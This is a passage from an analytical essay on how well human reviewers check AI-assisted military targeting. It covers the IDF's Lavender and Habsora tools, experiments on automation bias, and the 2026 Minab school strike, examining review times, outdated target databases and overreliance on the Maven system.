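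Even this estimate assumes that the lawyers take no breaks and reject no files. If they rejected a fifth of them, they would have to review 45 an hour to approve 36, which would leave about 13 minutes for each.

The number of lawyers is the weakest part of the calculation. The Jerusalem Post reports that as many as three dozen full-time international lawyers and about 100 reservists gave legal advice during the war. If half of them were on shift at any time, about 68 lawyers would have been working at once.

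| Lawyers on shift | Average minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 10 (Elliott's guess) | 17 |
| 25 (half of Mimran's maximum) | 42 |
| 68 (half of the later total) | 113 |

The last row is an upper limit, because those lawyers covered seven fronts over two years and did much besides reviewing targets. With any realistic staffing, the average was well under two hours. Lawyers could not have spent days on every target during those 100 hours, but these figures don't measure how carefully they used the time they had.

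The lawyers may also have done much of the review before the war. The IDF keeps a "target bank" of planned targets, and the *New York Times* investigation found that the air force "raced through" a database of militants. If 27 of the 36 targets each hour came from such files and needed only a five-minute check, ten lawyers would have about 52 minutes for each of the nine new ones.

Old target files save time only while they are accurate. The American standards limit how old the latest intelligence on a target can be. If the intelligence is older than that, the target comes off the list and has to be vetted and validated again before it can return. Elliott added that a known site still needs an up-to-date collateral damage estimate.

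The time a reviewer needs also varies greatly with the target. Schmitt points out that a rocket launcher can be verified very quickly, while establishing the status of a person who is not currently fighting takes far more effort. Seventeen minutes might be ample for a launcher in a field but far too little for a man asleep in a block of flats.

Cox dismissed the charge of inadequate legal review as conjecture. Elliott also argued that because Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, few targets apart from active rocket sites were urgent enough to justify a shortened process. If he is right, the IDF could have given reviewers more time by striking more slowly. Merriam, who admires the Israeli lawyers, warned in *Inside IDF Targeting* (Articles of War, October 2023) that the scale of the war would strain Israeli intelligence and increase the risk of mistakes.

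The formula applies to every other reviewer. If three commanders had split the approvals, each would have had five minutes per target. Nobody outside the IDF knows how many commanders there were, or how many targets they approved at once as a list.

### What happens when nominations rise tenfold

If an AI tool raises the number of nominations from 36 to 360 an hour while the number of lawyers stays at ten, each lawyer has 100 seconds to review a file.

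The lawyers could insist on 17 minutes per file, but they would still finish only 36 an hour, and nearly 3,900 files would be waiting by the end of a 12-hour shift. To review every file at the old standard, the force would need 100 lawyers on shift. Otherwise, it has to let some files through without legal review or leave most of them unused.

American vetting has already come under this kind of pressure. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still advised commanders not to skip vetting, but in 2018 they warned against vetting every target.

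More nominations do not necessarily make review worse. A tool that puts all the relevant records in one place may let a lawyer find in one minute what used to take ten. A force with enough aircraft and bombs to strike only 36 targets an hour could also use a longer list to choose the 10% with the strongest evidence. But planners usually rank targets by military value, and the most valuable target on a list may be one of the least certain.

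### Records that would show whether review is real

Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer who considers Israeli procedures similar to American ones, argued in an article reposted by JINSA that judging the legality of an attack requires examining the decisions that led to it, not just its results. Outsiders would need several kinds of record to do this.

The rejection rate is the most obvious measure of how carefully reviewers check targets. Mimran and Dahan say that the target room rejects targets "at times", which could mean one in five or one in a thousand. A low rate could mean that reviewers are lax or that good analysts send forward few bad files. Changes in the rate would be more informative. If reviewers reject 15 per cent of files in a quiet month and 1 per cent when nominations rise tenfold, they have probably lowered their standard.

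Software can log how long each file stays open. The shortest times matter more than the average, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds of very short ones. A file can be open without anyone reading it, so the log needs to be compared with what the reviewer wrote. A note such as "trader rents the southern half, attack only after 8 p.m." could come only from someone who had looked at that file, unlike "meets criteria", which could appear on any file.

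The 2016 standards already require American staff to record some of this, namely the agencies' votes, the reasons for any disagreement, and when and why a target came off a list. Israeli lawyers' three marks could provide similar figures. Either military could publish monthly totals without naming a target or a source.

It would also help to know what share of strikes commanders classed as urgent, since those receive the least review. A sudden rise in that share might reflect heavier fighting, or officers might have been labeling strikes urgent to avoid legal review.

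Finally, outsiders would need to know who has the authority to halt a strike, how often those people have done so, and whether anyone overruled them. Formally, an Israeli legal adviser can block a planned target and a pilot can turn back. But a junior officer with the same authority may never use it after seeing a colleague lose a post for stopping an attack, so the record should include what happened to people who objected.

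## How reviewers treat machine recommendations

Without such records, outsiders have two kinds of evidence about whether reviewers really test a machine's recommendations. Israeli officers have told journalists how they used Lavender in the first months of the war, and researchers have run experiments in which people decide whether to accept a machine's advice. The officers were describing real targeting, but nobody outside the IDF can check their accounts. Few of the experiments involve tasks much like reviewing a target file, although other researchers can check them.

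### What officers said about Lavender

For his April 2024 investigation in *+972*, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers with first-hand involvement. He reported that the Lavender software had at one stage marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone. One officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. They did so knowing that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

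In the *Guardian* report *‘The machine did it coldly’*, McKernan and Davies (2024) quoted an officer who had handled dozens of targets a day and felt he contributed nothing beyond a "stamp of approval".

If 10 per cent of the marked people were not militants, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that each target was male would probably have removed few of them.

### How long 37,000 reviews would take

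An Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Whether every target on Lavender's list could be reviewed depends on how thorough the review has to be and how many people can do it. A *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reported that Israel's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war. If they worked in three equal shifts, about 100 were on duty at any time.

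| Time per person on the list | Total work | Time needed by 100 analysts on duty day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 19 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 days |

The real times would have been longer, since the same soldiers also had to vet Habsora's suggestions. Even so, they could have spent half an hour on each name within the first weeks of the war, which had lasted six months when the reports appeared. To spend five hours on each, the IDF would have had to wait or put forward fewer names.

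An officer who approved 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each would have spent 20 minutes a day on the task, so the length of the list does not explain why the reviews were so short. He may have had much other work, or the 20 seconds may have covered only a last look after colleagues had examined the file. The officers said they spent so little time because nobody required more of them.

### Fewer sources and less information

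The *Post*'s investigation, published about 14 months into the war, drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It reported that vetting a suggestion from Habsora or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, a less uniform practice than the April reports described.

The *Post* also reports that the IDF relaxed a rule on corroborating targets. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources before it entered the target bank. A prediction from Lavender needed two pieces of "human-derived intelligence". Two people said that the IDF cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained users in the Gaza Division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. One source thought halving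 the work was acceptable in wartime, but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work".

In a hypothetical area of 500,000 adults, fighters made up 97 per cent of the list after two independent checks, 79 per cent after one and 32 per cent with none. The true figures for Gaza are unknown, but going from one check to none would reduce the share of fighters much more than going from two to one.

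An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation had come from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. Not knowing that he is relying on a machine may keep a commander from trusting it too much, but it also leaves him no reason to ask for the extra checks that a machine's suggestion might need.

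One unit had to estimate how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, and some commanders received the result as a colour. The unit's software counted the phones connecting to a nearby mobile tower and divided that by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. If 1,000 people normally live in a district and 240 phones connect, the software shows 24 per cent, which is green. But if another 160 people are there with flat batteries or no phone, such as children, the true figure is 40 per cent. The soldier who described the method was stunned by how simple it was, but a commander who saw only the green light would have had no reason to share his doubts.

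Reviewers also need the skill to spot mistakes. An internal audit found that some of the software for processing Arabic got important slang wrong. Unit 8200 had meanwhile cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. These were among the people most likely to catch a bad translation or say that the tools were overrated. Sariel, who led the unit, had written that AI could remove the "human bottleneck" in producing targets, but checking was part of that bottleneck.

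Mimran, who has done the most to popularise the early-stage claim, shares some of this concern. He told the *Post* that AI was "a game-changer" for speed, but he did not think it was one for quality.

### The Israeli denials

The IDF rejects the reports. It calls Lavender a database and denies that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist. It also told the *Guardian* that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It told the *Post* that claims that its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark", and that the tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official added that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation.

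The IDF's public account rejects as "completely false" media claims that the tools select targets autonomously and that the IDF uses them to strike unlawfully. Neither denial covers how long people spend on a review, and Elliott observes that the IDF does not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews, the central allegation about the reviewers. This silence is weak evidence that the report is true, because an army may have good reasons for not discussing how long its procedures take.

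### How much weight the unnamed officers can bear

Cox, the former US military lawyer who debated Elliott, objected that outsiders cannot tell whether reporters' unnamed sources are unbiased and well informed. He considered it dangerous to accuse an army of widespread crimes based on what he called conjecture and hearsay. Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims. But the officers had a good reason to stay anonymous, because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission.

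Several outlets agree, but their reports are not all independent. *+972* shared its sources' accounts with the *Guardian*, so the two April reports rest on the same testimony. The *Post* is better corroboration because it did its own interviews and obtained documents, although some of its sources may also have spoken to *+972*. Both *+972* and the *Post* report that officers sometimes checked only a target's sex. The figure of 20 seconds comes only from the *+972* investigation, and the *Post*'s range starts at three minutes. It is safer to conclude that some reviews in the early weeks were perfunctory than that 20 seconds was normal across the IDF.

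Elliott replied to Cox that he trusted the outlets' methods and that the IDF's own statements matched many of their facts. The statements do match the outlets' reporting on what the tools do and how fast the air force was striking. However, they describe the rules for review but not its quality in practice.

### Elliott's reconciliation

Elliott reconciles the two accounts by reading the IDF as describing how the procedure was designed and the officers as describing how it was used. In his reconstruction, the IDF built Lavender, Habsora and Fire Factory before October 2023 to make a targeting team's work easier by giving analysts layers of data to investigate. Under pressure, he argues, teams came to use the tools to validate targets, and accepted an entry on the screen as sufficient confirmation when it should have prompted an inquiry.

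This hypothesis explains how the IDF can cite regulations that forbid what its officers say they did, without assuming that either side is lying. Elliott goes further and says the tools became an accelerant for collective revenge. He bases this claim about motive on the public mood and the defence minister's statement about removing restraints. The rest of the hypothesis does not depend on it.

Given the *Post*'s later findings, some of the haste may have been official policy. If the IDF lowered the requirement from two sources to one, an officer who used one source was following the new rules, though not the old ones. The current public account says that no suggestion may be the sole basis for a target, but it does not state how many other sources an analyst needs. The cases with no corroboration at all look more like the breakdown Elliott describes.

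### Automation bias and its opposite

Even conscientious reviewers may trust a machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. They may accept a wrong suggestion, for example by confirming a man as a fighter although the file contains his hospital records. They may also miss something, such as a school beside the target, because the machine did not flag it. Just Security warned in July 2026 that operators may defer to AI despite contradictory evidence, and that people who rely on such systems may lose the skills they need to judge independently.

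People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. In targeting, such distrust could lead a reviewer to dismiss a machine's correct warning that a building is a clinic.

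A high approval rate does not show whether a reviewer approves too many wrong nominations or rejects too many good ones. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 90 good ones, leaving 830 targets, of which 20 (2.4 per cent) are mistakes. A second reviewer rejects only 20 of the wrong ones and 9 good ones, leaving 971 targets, of which 80 (8.2 per cent) are mistakes. The second reviewer approved 97 per cent of the nominations, but a reviewer with a nearly perfect tool could be right to approve the same share. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which nominations were wrong, which is much easier to establish in a laboratory than in a war.

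The reports from Gaza cannot separate automation bias from other causes either. RUSI's analysis attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue among analysts. An officer who approves a name because his superior wants a hundred by evening may not trust the software.

### Identifying aircraft and enemies

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. The researchers then gave some of them a suggestion, said to come from either a human analyst or an AI system, and described that source as more or less competent. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

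People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on how the adviser's competence was described and how difficult the picture was.

The task resembles target review in that people had to classify a military object from limited evidence. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no file to consult, no superior waiting and no lives at risk. The result is most useful as a warning that a short introductory course could take officers from ignorance to overconfidence.

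In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to the decision to kill. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. One image then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could reconsider before deciding whether to fire. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians and of the destruction that drone strikes cause.

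In the first study, 135 students worked with a robot that was either in the room or on a screen. In the second, 423 people took part online with robots that looked more or less human. The robots' advice was random, but when a robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision more than half the time in the first study and about two thirds of the time in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to close to chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and a more human appearance increased trust only slightly.

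Participants could not look at the image again, and nobody had told them that the robot's answers were guesses, so deferring to it was less foolish than the result suggests. A reviewer with time to reopen the intercepts is in a better position, but one with 20 seconds and no access to the raw data is in much the same position as these participants, except that the reviewer sees the machine's recommendation before making a judgment.

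### People with training and responsibility

Wrong machine recommendations also mislead experienced professionals, though less often than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82 and 46 per cent of the time.

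Target review is more like grading a scan with a suggested answer beside it than like remembering a symbol. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them and knew how to read it. They also saw a suggestion before forming a view, as an Israeli analyst does when Habsora proposes a building as a target.

Doctors showed a smaller effect in a 2025 trial. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 per cent, while the doctors given sound advice scored about 85 per cent. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Of these tasks, judging a written case with facts that point to different conclusions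 is probably the closest to reviewing a target file.

None of these experiments tested serving officers, but soldiers have made the same kind of mistake in combat. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused much more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the battery's crew lacked a signal that might have corrected the classification. A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later observed that Patriot operators were trained to trust the software.

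The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them. Most target reviewers face no such danger, and their time pressure usually comes from their own side, which can reduce it.

### Making reviewers judge first

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with people who judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, and reduced it more when people saw the advice before making up their minds.

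The remedy has limits. Participants in both the aircraft and drone studies also answered first, and many in the drone study still deferred to the machine. It is also hard to apply to a tool that chooses what people look at. When Habsora picks one building out of thousands, the analyst knows from the start that the software flagged it as suspicious. A headquarters could mix the suggested buildings with ordinary ones and hide which were which, but using equal numbers of each would double the work. It would be easier to give a second reviewer the evidence without the score or the first officer's conclusion.

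### Planting errors

Supervisors can also insert false cases to keep reviewers alert, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The need is greatest when the machine is usually right, because reviewers may miss a larger share of wrong nominations when these are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools among other objects. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did.

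In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested planted errors as a training method. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced the adviser failing during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small, and participants could check the advice against clear readings, which people reviewing intelligence often lack.

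If a force tested reviewers by planting false files in live targeting, a file they missed could lead to a strike. The force would have to use old cases with known answers in exercises, or make sure that no planted file could reach the people who order attacks. Reviewers would also have to find out what they had missed, because in ordinary targeting they may never learn that they approved the wrong man.

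### Requiring reasons

Asking reviewers for written reasons can help or do harm, depending on whether accepting or rejecting a recommendation takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they found engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, while those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

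A targeting system that lets an officer approve with one click but demands a paragraph for a rejection would create an incentive to approve. Requiring a specific reason for approval, such as a supporting source the tool had not used, would reverse that incentive. An older experiment with a simulated flight task offers some support for this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who has to answer mainly for the number of targets has no comparable reason to check the tool's recommendations.

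Slower or more demanding designs are also unpopular. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several, including one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion, with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. Tired analysts would probably look for ways around such designs.

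### Training

The evidence for training as a remedy is mixed. The doctors still followed bad advice after their course, although the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but some of that training taught them the wrong thing. Practice with a tool's actual failures looks more promising than general lessons about AI, especially if soldiers use the same data and screens as in their work. The soldiers in the Gaza Division who reportedly skipped corroboration had not received adequate training of any kind.

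These results make it unlikely that a human reviewer will catch most of a tool's mistakes by default. They also show that people's performance depends on how the task is designed, so an army could improve it. But the experiments measured mistakes by people who were free to disagree with the tool. A reviewer who expects trouble for rejecting targets also needs protection from superiors, which changes to the interface can't provide.

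### The warning to Congress

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), in Military Times, reported that witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They spoke at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the House of Representatives. The hearing notice listed decision-support systems among its subjects and the erosion of "meaningful human control" among its concerns. The witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and Feldstein, the former official who had criticised using such systems to generate as many targets as possible.

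Several of the witnesses came from organisations that campaign on military AI, so their alarm is unsurprising, and their warnings add no new data. The warnings are consistent with the experiments, though, in which people had full authority to overrule the machine but often failed to do so. An officer who approved every target after 20 seconds would satisfy a rule that required only human approval. A rule meant to ensure human control would have to state what the officer must examine and how long a strike can wait for that review.

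## The Minab school strike as a test of the later stages

Reviewers can have years to examine a target and still miss a mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and according to press accounts of the American inquiry, US target records still listed it as military. It was a fixed site on a prepared list, so nobody had to identify it within minutes, as American forces had to do with the van at Barisha. Reviewers at the later stages of targeting therefore had about as good a chance of catching the error as they ever get.

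### The strike and the number of dead

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the school phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools nationwide were closing, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Many pupils were still inside when the missiles hit. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45 and counts three missiles. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths, quotes a teacher who remembered two missiles, the first at about 11:16. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the school.

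The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that they were accurate guided weapons that had not gone astray. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door on the same day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, and about four months after the strike President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

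Estimates of the death toll differ by about a dozen.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in the first days | 168 | Not consistently reported |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157, all identified by name | 123 |

The lower figures are more reliable. Airwars built its count from individual names and looked for a second source for each person on the prosecutor's list. The prosecutor also lowered his own government's figure of 168, which Iranian officials had turned into a slogan. Airwars does not rule out a total as high as 168.

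### A correct note in the wrong system

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had also had an online presence for years.

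The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the official target database, still listed the building as part of the base. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that entry to create the coordinates for the strike.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that an analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database. An American official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before but that the people who developed targets did not know. Neither report names its source, so the two may share one.

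The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. When journalists asked the DIA about these faults, a spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

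The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and that the imagery they used was seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence went up, so their age alone cannot explain why staff missed the change. Sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article by Albergotti (2026) for the news site Semafor, suggest that the new walls and entrance stood out only to someone who compared recent images with older ones. A reviewer with a single photograph and the label "naval facility" would have seen a building beside a naval base and had little reason to question the label.

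One American system had the correct information about the Minab site, but nobody was required to check it. In the Belgrade embassy bombing, by contrast, the databases that staff consulted lacked the correct information.

### How target data ages

Entries in a target database go out of date as sites change use. If, for example, 2 per cent of listed sites change use each year, the share that has changed after *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. On a list of 1,000 sites last checked seven years ago, about 132 entries would be out of date, compared with about 20 if analysts had checked every site a year ago.

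The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. At the same invented rate, 18 per cent of the sites would have changed after 10 years and 33 per cent after 20.

The real rates at which sites change use are unknown and surely vary by type of site. Runways rarely become civilian sites, while offices and barracks change hands more often, and some changes leave a site in military use. But outdated entries add to any errors already in the list. If analysts were right about 95 per cent of sites at the start, only about 82 per cent of the entries would still be right seven years later. A reviewer who sees "confirmed" without a date cannot tell whether the entry was checked recently or seven years ago.

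The American limit on the age of target intelligence works only if each review requires a new look at the site. If reviewers merely reread the entry and the system records a new date, the information will seem fresher than it is. It is not publicly known whether this happened with the Minab entry.

### The checks before the missiles

The naval compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, according to Albergotti's sources, most of them former military officials. CENTCOM maintains the list and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of satellite images. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested one before the Minab strike.

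It is also unclear whether CENTCOM requested vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies, though the command did review its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

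The most serious allegation comes from three unnamed sources, who told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". The sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike. CENTCOM did not respond to The New Arab's questions about the report.

The significance of the warning depends on how many targets carried one. If only a few did, officers ignored a specific warning about a handful of sites. If most of the old entries did, the warning did little to single out the school, and the important decision was to start the war before analysts had worked through the list. The New Arab's summary suggests the second possibility, since it reports that analysts could not update all the information in time.

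Other reviewers would have had trouble finding the mistake from the file. According to Just Security, a legal review based on the old classification would not have revealed it. A collateral damage estimate based on the same entry would not have counted any children.

The choice of weapon removed another chance to call off the strike, because a Tomahawk fired from a ship has no crew aboard to notice a playground and turn back. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the next. The teacher quoted by Airwars remembered less than a minute between them, which would have left no time to do so. Other witnesses described staff moving children to a prayer room and calling their parents after the first explosion, which suggests a longer gap.

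### The loss of civilian-harm staff

In 2025 the Pentagon dismissed or moved most of the people whose job was to prevent this kind of mistake. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered it to create in late 2022, shrank from 40 staff to nine that year. CENTCOM's team went from ten to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the wider programme's plan to map where civilians were before an attack.

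Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating the no-strike lists. If the school had been on one of those lists, planners would have found two contradictory entries for the same building, and someone would have had to find out which was right.

The cuts may still have made no difference to this school. Bryant said the no-strike list was well known to be out of date while he worked there. The school had been separate from the base for at least six years before Congress ordered the center's creation, and no earlier team had corrected the entry. Bryant and his former colleagues also have an interest in showing that their work was valuable. But civilian-harm specialists reportedly never assessed the site before the strike, and a larger team might have done so.

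### The dispute over AI

The first detailed account of AI's role came in March from Albergotti, whose sources blamed the people who collect intelligence and study satellite photographs. They said AI was used mainly to find unknown or moving targets and was unlikely to have made this error, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Just Security reported at about the same time that officials considered an AI error unlikely.

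The accounts changed in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that the Maven Smart System had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much. In October, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished findings listed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI as causes, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Several outlets have repeated these claims, but they all rely on Bloomberg's reporting and should count as one source.

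The accounts place the main failure at different stages.

| Main failure | Stage | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts never corrected the record | Target development, years before the war | Linked databases, or a new look at the site |
| Officers bypassed warnings about old data | Final review and approval | Leaving flagged sites off the first day's list |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendation too much | Ranking and review of the first day's targets | Checking each site against a source Maven had not used |

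All three failures could have occurred. Analysts may have left the wrong label in place for years, Maven may have carried it into a list of recommended strikes, and people may have approved the list too readily. Just Security had suggested before Bloomberg's report that software could have given an old human error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

If CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are both right, staff relied on software when it recommended a target but overrode software when it warned them about the data. Automation bias alone would not explain this pattern, but pressure to have enough targets ready for the first day would.

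Maven probably did not put the building on the target list, since the official entry was much older than the system, but it may have affected the date of the attack. Iran closed its schools on the morning of the strike, so an attack a day later would probably have hit an empty building. If Maven's ranking moved the site to the first day, many of the children may have died because of it. However, human planners could easily have made the same choice, because a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz is an obvious target for the start of a war with Iran.

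David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg also reported that people made the decision and that Maven only gave them information. Neither account establishes what those people knew about the building when they approved the strike.

### What investigators have not published

Public evidence establishes that the building was a working school, that outsiders could see this from satellite images and the internet, and that guided missiles destroyed it. The United States was almost certainly responsible. Nearly everything reported about the targeting process, including the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the excessive trust in Maven, comes from unnamed officials. The reports about the outdated database entry are the best supported, because several news organisations obtained them separately and they fit the site's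 visible history.

An American general from outside CENTCOM carried out the main investigation and submitted findings in April, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* in The Jerusalem Post, which summarises another CNN report. An official said CENTCOM then needed more time to examine mistakes going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Pentagon officials reportedly planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. They had announced no release date by 23 October. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and gave details within a month.

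The delay affects targeting as well as accountability. Staff completed the first two parts of the standard damage assessment within a week of the strike. The third part, in which DIA analysts usually study all available intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. One of CNN's sources said the third part could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Only a few officers could see what the investigators had learned, while commanders were still attacking Iran and might have had other old entries on their target lists.

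The UN mission was more critical than the leaked accounts. It found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

### One record behind every check

Suppose five people independently review a target file, and each has a 90 per cent chance of noticing an error visible in it. All five will miss such an error only once in 100,000 times. But if the file consistently describes a school as a naval building, adding reviewers who read only the file will not help, because nothing in it reveals the error. One person who opened a recent photograph and had an even chance of recognising the playground would halve the risk of missing the error.

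This could have happened without any AI if analysts, lawyers and commanders had passed round a paper file with the same wrong label. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI was the main cause, but it also counts against the early-stage claim, which depends on later reviewers catching early errors. Habsora and Lavender carry the same risk because they also start from existing records.

The Minab strike alone cannot show how often the checks fail. When a reviewer removes a school from a target list, the correction usually goes unreported, and a mistaken strike on a disused warehouse may never lead to an investigation. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the first day's proposed targets the reviewers rejected, or how many of the entries they approved were also out of date.

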